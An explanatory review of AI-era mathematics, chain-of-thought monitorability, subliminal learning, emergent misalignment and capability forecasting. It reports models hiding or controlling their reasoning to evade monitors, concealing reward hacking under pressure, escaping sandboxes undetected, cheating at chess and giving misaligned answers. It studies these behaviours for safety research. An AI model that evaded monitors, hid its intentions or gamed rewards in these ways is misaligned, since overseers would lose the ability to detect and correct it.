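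People also posed the questions. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function is a partial exception, which it reached after staff asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude used about 60 subagents over a day and a half, according to Axios' *AI is changing math*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said the work showed that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

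### Do people understand the proofs?

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture before OpenAI produced a proof. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Proofs in this area encode each colour as a long string of symbols, so that checking a few positions can detect cheating. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and called it "some alien craziness" unlike either of the usual codes. She still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists.

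Some of the difficulty came from poor writing. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and many of its citations were irrelevant. When she asked Astra for clear statements of what one central component does, it produced them by combining claims from all over the paper. The day after the release, it seemed to Aaronson that people had understood almost none of the 372 groups of results. But number theorists worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks, so people may still be able to understand a proof that nobody understands on its first day.

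The proof of the full hypothesis is taking longer. Alpöge published only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, it reduced the proof to 13 statements in classical terms but did not prove any of them outright.

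OpenAI released model-written accounts of how the proof of each of Astra's ten results from August came about. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that these accounts are reconstructions based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish, so readers cannot check them against that reasoning. A written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked, in which case Lean's check confirms the theorem but not the written explanation. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

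Many mathematicians work on problems mainly to find explanations. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, a famous problem is useful because the effort to solve it usually produces new methods, which others then simplify and teach. They warn that companies that treat solved problems as a benchmark may establish whether statements are true or false without producing such methods.

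Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that it may "take a village" to interpret an AI's proof, as it already does for some human ones. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The reply is partly fair, but mathematicians developed that classification over decades and could question one another, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of results in a day. The evidence so far shows that people's understanding lags behind AI's proofs, but it includes no case in which experts studied an AI's proof at length and still couldn't understand it. People may be able to catch up if they get the time and the help, as grandmasters did when they learned chess concepts from AlphaZero.

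### Questions without a checker

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised Astra's results but warned against generalising from them. In Harvey's summary, Marcus argues that cancer research, military strategy and most real-world decisions lack the right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice that mathematics offers. OpenAI's own researchers similarly told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for more general AI will be more loosely specified and harder to judge.

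OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra fit this objection. The model scored 98% on Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, compared with 83% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It improved much less on two life-science benchmarks, from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench and from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. This is weak evidence, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and a high score doesn't show that a model has discovered anything.

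Astra has also made discoveries outside mathematics. While OpenAI was testing whether Astra could exploit recent software flaws, the model found and used two previously unknown ones. But an attack on a program either works or fails, so computer security, like mathematics, provides the right-or-wrong feedback that Marcus describes.

A proposed cancer drug has no such quick test. Even if a model proposed an effective one, confirming this could take years of laboratory work and trials in patients.

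## Can people still read the reasoning of models trained on outcomes?

A proof shows what a model concluded, but not necessarily how it got there. The chain of thought is closer to a record of the work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading the chain of thought gives overseers an unusual opportunity to catch a model that intends to misbehave. The paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations, also warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

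### Why chains of thought start out readable

A base model learns to write from people, so its reasoning at first resembles human worked solutions. If the model writes a chain of thought *c* and then an answer *a*, reinforcement learning on outcomes maximises E[*r*(*a*)], so the chain affects the reward only through the answer. Two chains that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same reward on average, even if one is in plain English and the other in private abbreviations. If the abbreviations lead to the right answer slightly more often, training favours them. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model slows such changes, but it doesn't specifically penalise the ones that make the text harder to read.

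In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that if developers reward outcomes and don't grade the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.

Current language models also have to write down difficult reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes this to the transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of a calculation. If a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence, the model must write down intermediate results at least nine times.

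### Mixed languages and unreadable passages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained the later model R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Mixing languages is a mild problem, because bilingual readers can still follow the text and others can use a translation program.

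*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Arun Jose, 2025) reports more serious problems. Jose had a language model grade the legibility of reasoning from 14 models. Most of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave readable answers. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

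Jose also tested whether the unreadable passages helped models answer correctly. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the passages helped, although removing them also left gaps in the text, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. But across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility did not correlate with accuracy, which fits the idea that much of the unreadable text is a by-product of training.

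AISI could generally understand the reasoning of a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, when it examined the raw text for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra wrote in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and used more phrases with no clear meaning, though some of these would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. These findings come from single exchanges, and AISI had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks. Astra is far more capable than the models in Jose's study, so greater ability has not so far led to a language that people can't understand.

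### Readable, faithful and useful for monitoring

A chain of thought is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. If a model chooses answer B because of a hint in the question, then writes a clear argument for B that never mentions the hint, its chain is readable but unfaithful. A chain that leaves out most of the computation can still help people spot misconduct, for example if it mentions a plan to cheat.

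*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026) measured faithfulness by giving open-weight models misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the chain of thought nor the answer acknowledged it. When the chain of thought did acknowledge the hint, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. Reading the chain of thought therefore reveals many influences that the answer omits, but not all of them.

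In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested whether one model could catch another's misbehavior by reading its reasoning. GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o could detect reward hacking, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

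Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a score that combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

A monitor that detects 90% of reward hacks and clears 80% of honest solutions scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

By this measure, Astra's chains of thought were less useful to a monitor than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. It remained in a health test where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's actions were more useful to a monitor than Sol's, but monitors that saw both the actions and the reasoning still generally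 did worse with Astra.

### Why OpenAI can rely less on this kind of monitoring

Pachocki, who was also one of the authors of the 2025 joint paper, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

1. Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.
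2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The system card has measurements that bear on the second and third reasons.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its chain of thought (OpenAI, chains of 750–1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
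| Followed an instruction about its chain of thought (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems it could solve without a chain of thought (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI tested whether a model could control its reasoning by having it answer a question while following a rule about that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to make it misleading. Control was weaker in longer chains of reasoning, as it had been with earlier models.

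The times in the last row measure difficulty by estimating how long a person would need for contest problems that the model solves half the time. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data. In December, AISI's estimates were about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for the earlier models it had tested, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the study behind those estimates, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

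OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded, especially when the monitor had access only to its chain of thought. But Astra apparently could not conceal reasoning it needed to write down. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems during coding work, a monitor with full access always detected this. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

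*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, disputes this. A model could write out the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan and leave the rest unwritten, just as a revolutionary whose notebook is read by the secret police can still use it to write down train times. The mathematics test does not rule this out, because the monitor in that test was looking for reasoning that the model had to write down.

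Models may also behave differently in practice than when they are told to hide something. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents of real misconduct left a lot of evidence in reasoning and activity logs, but still recommends protecting those logs from models that might try to tamper with them.

### Did self-generated data cause the decline?

The title of *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests that in March 2026 OpenAI considered models' poor control over their reasoning a safety advantage. More reinforcement learning had seemed to reduce that control, but with Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chains of thought and that changes to the network's design had not caused the increase.

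OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that the kind of training described in earlier sections can make models harder to monitor. The study measured this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, both of which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies for how well monitoring would work.

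The same study found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. Since pretraining still relies heavily on human text, a model could become harder to monitor just by getting better at imitating people. Part of the decline therefore does not come from self-generated data or from going beyond human knowledge.

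*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was too steep for greater ability alone to explain. It suggests other possible causes, including a change to the network's design and the presence of pretraining text that describes how laboratories monitor chains of thought. OpenAI was still investigating the increase in control when it published the system card. Outsiders can't test these explanations without access to the training runs.

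### Reasoning without words

A model can also reason in vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Normally, the vector from the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token. The model picks one token and uses it as the next input, so the rest of the information in that vector has to be recomputed or is lost. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that uses the vector itself as the next input instead of a token. Training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with these vectors.

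Hao and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to test Coconut, a method in which the model reasons in vectors instead of written words. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 12,288 bits. The vector can also keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. On a test of logical planning, Coconut was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it did worse than written reasoning, with 34.1% against 42.9%.

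Another approach, called recurrent depth, passes a token through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the earlier example, ten passes through 100 layers would allow all 1,000 steps with no written tokens in between. Astra reportedly uses a small amount of recurrent depth. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI thinks this has done little harm to monitoring so far.

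If models did most of their reasoning this way, making the text more legible or faithful would no longer help much. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this kind of monitoring. One is that complex reasoning must require a chain of thought, and reasoning in vectors would break that condition. Monitors could still use the model's actions and internal activity.

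### What the remedies cost

Developers can train models to write reasoning that others can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) describes one method, tested on school mathematics problems. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They trained a larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a separate role, wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions meant to be correct. But the larger model's accuracy rose only about half as much as when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. The method also does not ensure that a solution describes how the model found the answer.

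*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward based on mutual information, which here measures how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its output. The reward requires neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misconduct. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through compression, and monitoring improved in all three. But a private code could in principle be as informative as plain English, so mutual information alone does not guarantee that people can read the reasoning.

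Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent is riskier. Baker and colleagues found that with too much of this training, a model kept hacking its reward but stopped revealing its intention. Google saw a similar effect in a small experimental run, according to a passage from its Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). When training put pressure on the visible reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

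OpenAI therefore tries not to supervise its models' reasoning. It hid the chains of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users partly to protect the reasoning from such pressure. This gives up a direct way to correct bad reasoning. Astra's increased control also shows that leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough.

Monitors that read only actions avoid the problem, but they also have limits. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, 凤凰网科技 reports. Earlier models had managed less than 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes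 that needed the most complex actions.

Pachocki hopes to combine chains of thought with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Developers already do some monitoring with simple probes like those that found chess concepts in AlphaZero. These probes don't depend on what the model writes. But a probe for deception would need to be trained on examples of deception, and it could miss forms that those examples didn't cover.

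## What do models inherit from the models whose output they learn from?

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that a reader would not find in the text. In experiments since 2025, models have picked up preferences and faults from the model that produced their training data, even though the data never mentioned them.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. The main experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, later repeated with other models, works as follows:

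1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of arbitrary numbers, such as 145, 267, 389.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.

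The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Cloud and colleagues also trained control students on numbers from a model without the prompt, and these chose owls 12% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect, so the signal did not depend only on which numbers the teacher favoured.

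Misaligned teacher models, which give harmful answers their developers would not want, also passed on that trait to student models trained on their numbers, code or chains of thought. Live Science reports that one student proposed ending suffering "by eliminating humanity".

The effect largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues point out in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The numbers therefore do not contain a message about owls that every model could decode.

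### Why learning numbers changes the answer about animals

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that makes it favour owls. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any inputs, that step cannot make the student favour owls less, and will usually make it favour them more.

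A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. The network's liking for owls is *a*, and its output on a number task is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is trained only on that number output. Both weights contribute equally to it, so training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as the teacher does. If the student were a different network, whose number output depended on *b* and a third weight *c*, matching the teacher's numbers would leave its liking for owls unchanged.

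In general, let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how small changes in the weights affect the output on the chosen inputs. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*δ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*δ. How far that step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|²,

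which is never negative. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for networks that have separate outputs for the trait and for the imitation task.

Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora tested this with small image networks in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher but trained only on images of random noise, learning to match three extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance.

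The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, but about 78% of them had a small component in that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

### Which traits transfer

In language models, much of the effect seems to come from a single direction in the network's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt about an animal shifts the teacher's activity in a certain direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. They could partly predict which preferences would transfer by adding the teacher's shift to an untrained model. When the added shift never made that model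 favour the animal, as with raccoons and frogs, students did not pick up the preference either.

The effect varies widely between models and traits. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, one Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The Ministral model showed almost no effect, and for a few animals the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. Even where the effect was strong, people would struggle to detect it in the data. A simple classifier that tried to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

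In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same. The effect also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. These results make the experiments weaker evidence about what happens when developers retrain whole models. But Kitkana and Arora trained all of their student's weights, so the underlying mechanism does not require LoRA.

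*Beyond Owls* shows that a teacher model can pass on more than simple preferences to a student. In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that had seen only this teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. Another student tried to cheat in 10.9% of chess games before training on numbers from a cheating teacher, and in 58.3% afterward. A third student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The students always remained below their teachers' level.

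Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a starting model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects, from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers, those that best fit a biased prompt. Training on the selected pairs can pass the bias to different models. The paper also presents a way to use such data to find a prompt that describes the hidden trait, which gives inspectors a tool.

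### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Faults can also spread when they are plainly visible in the data. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model then wrote insecure code about 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning, and suggested that AI should enslave humans, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

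In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make quick money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a number and contains no examples of malicious behaviour, so Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had some representation of a malicious character, which training made more active.

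The researchers broke the network's activity into millions of recurring features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

Such characters probably come from human writing, but training on human writing may not be enough to make a model adopt them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. The experiment does not show whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing caused the difference.

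### Cures that may only hide the problem

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment from insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such fixes can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when asked to format its answers like code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also remained misaligned when a prompt resembled the code data.

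In another remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training data that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then drop it after training. The model should then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, not as its normal conduct. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a test in a company's actual reinforcement learning, where telling a model that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment, although the model still learned to hack. Here too, *Conditional misalignment* found that prompts worded like the instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite.

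### Gender bias in generated biographies

Repeated training on generated text reduces variety, and it can also strengthen social bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the results.

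After each round, the model had to identify people's professions from real biographies. For each profession, the researchers measured the difference between the model's success rates for men and women. They averaged the squares of these differences to get an index, with higher values meaning more inequality.

| Training so far | Bias index | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1% |
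| 1 round of generated biographies | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| 3 rounds | 15.9 | 35.5% |
| 5 rounds | 19.4 | 32.1% |

The changes mostly exaggerated existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men. When the researchers reset the model before each round, so that training did not accumulate, the index still reached 17.9, so the generated text itself accounted for much of the increase.

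Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round fits this, but most of the later increase came after general knowledge had declined. Bias can also fall in later rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies from three human examples instead of completing real ones, the index peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, as the model got worse at the task overall.

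### Generating data to improve conduct

Developers also use generated data to pass on traits they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers using a written list of principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that users can still get around such training, and cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts much better.

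This is a reason to start earlier, in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data. After identical fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model with ordinary pretraining. A model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. The examples of good behavior may therefore explain only part of the benefit, and some may come from training on more text about AI behavior of any kind.

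The later training in that experiment used example answers and preferences, not long reinforcement learning. Evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which training a model on documents about its constitution improved its conduct in new situations, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, and this did not protect it from the misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

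A related method partly countered the effects of harmful fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a form of inoculation before fine-tuning models on risky advice. In the best-documented case, this reduced the share of misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on similar questions and from 41% to 17% on others.

### Predicting a student from its teacher

If traits can pass through harmless-looking data, inspecting the data is not enough to predict what a model will do. The source of the data and its grader also matter. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made Llama teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers about medicine or sport. They then used these teachers to train students, which started from the original Llama model, in three ways, using either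 general questions or mathematics problems.

| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after general questions | Misaligned answers after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's filtered text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own text, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. The middle row is the most relevant to self-generated data because those students trained only on text they had written themselves. They still picked up the teacher's misalignment through its scores. In a similar test on another model, filtering out the students' misaligned answers during training did not help.

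In a further experiment, Askin and colleagues had one model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities for the student to match. When the teacher had a fault in medical tutoring, its students gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever model had written the text. When the teacher's fault was in summarising sports texts, the students did so 13% to 16% of the time. The students also went wrong on the same kinds of task as their teacher. Someone could therefore have predicted a student's weak points much better by testing the teacher than by reading the training data.

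Good conduct also transferred. When misaligned students learned from a well-behaved teacher, their misalignment fell almost to the original model's level. Inheritance can thus make a student more predictable to someone who knows the teacher well. Testers can also use what they know about the data's source to choose their tests. For example, if they know that a model was trained on insecure code, they have reason to test it with prompts that look like code.

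A model that trains on its own earlier output always shares a starting point with its teacher, and hidden traits pass on most easily between models that do. Tests of the earlier version are therefore informative about the later one, but any fault those tests missed may carry over too. The earlier version is a less reliable guide when outside rewards, such as game results or checked proofs, push the new model towards behaviour its predecessor never showed.

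## Can the abilities of self-trained models be forecast?

Developers usually estimate what a larger model will be able to do by training smaller ones, measuring how fast they improve and extending the trend. This works well for average performance but much less well for particular abilities. The trends for models trained on self-generated data are often just as smooth, but researchers have tested them over smaller ranges, and a new training method can change the trend.

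### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one for pretraining:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other constants determine how quickly the rest shrinks. If α is 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term. Researchers estimate the constants from small models and calculate the loss of a large one before training it.

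Even these forecasts can go wrong. An influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed it gave their models too little data. A 2022 study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the unreliability of small experiments to poor tuning. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could see no law when they tried only four.

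The loss is an average over a large body of text, so developers cannot tell from a forecast of it which tasks a model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

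*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

### How smooth progress can look sudden

Part of the explanation is that small gains at each step multiply over a long task, as in the earlier five-step example. If a model's accuracy on each step is *p* and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 50-step task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

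| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 93% | 48% | 2.7% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |

As the model's success rate per step rises steadily from 90% to 99%, it goes from almost never completing the long task to usually completing it. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with a 90% success rate per step would have about a 60% chance of scoring zero, and testers might well conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

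Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most reported jumps in ability come from how researchers measure performance. When they counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's sums instead of marking each sum right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92% of the jumps that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for a near miss. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

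This argument explains many jumps, but it doesn't make them easy to forecast. Someone who needs a whole 50-step task done gets little benefit from a model that completes 45 steps. Small errors in forecasting accuracy per step also grow with the length of the task. A model with 98% accuracy per step completes the task 36% of the time, so a forecaster who expected 99% per step would overestimate the completion rate by 24 points.

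Later work has also found jumps that the choice of metric cannot explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

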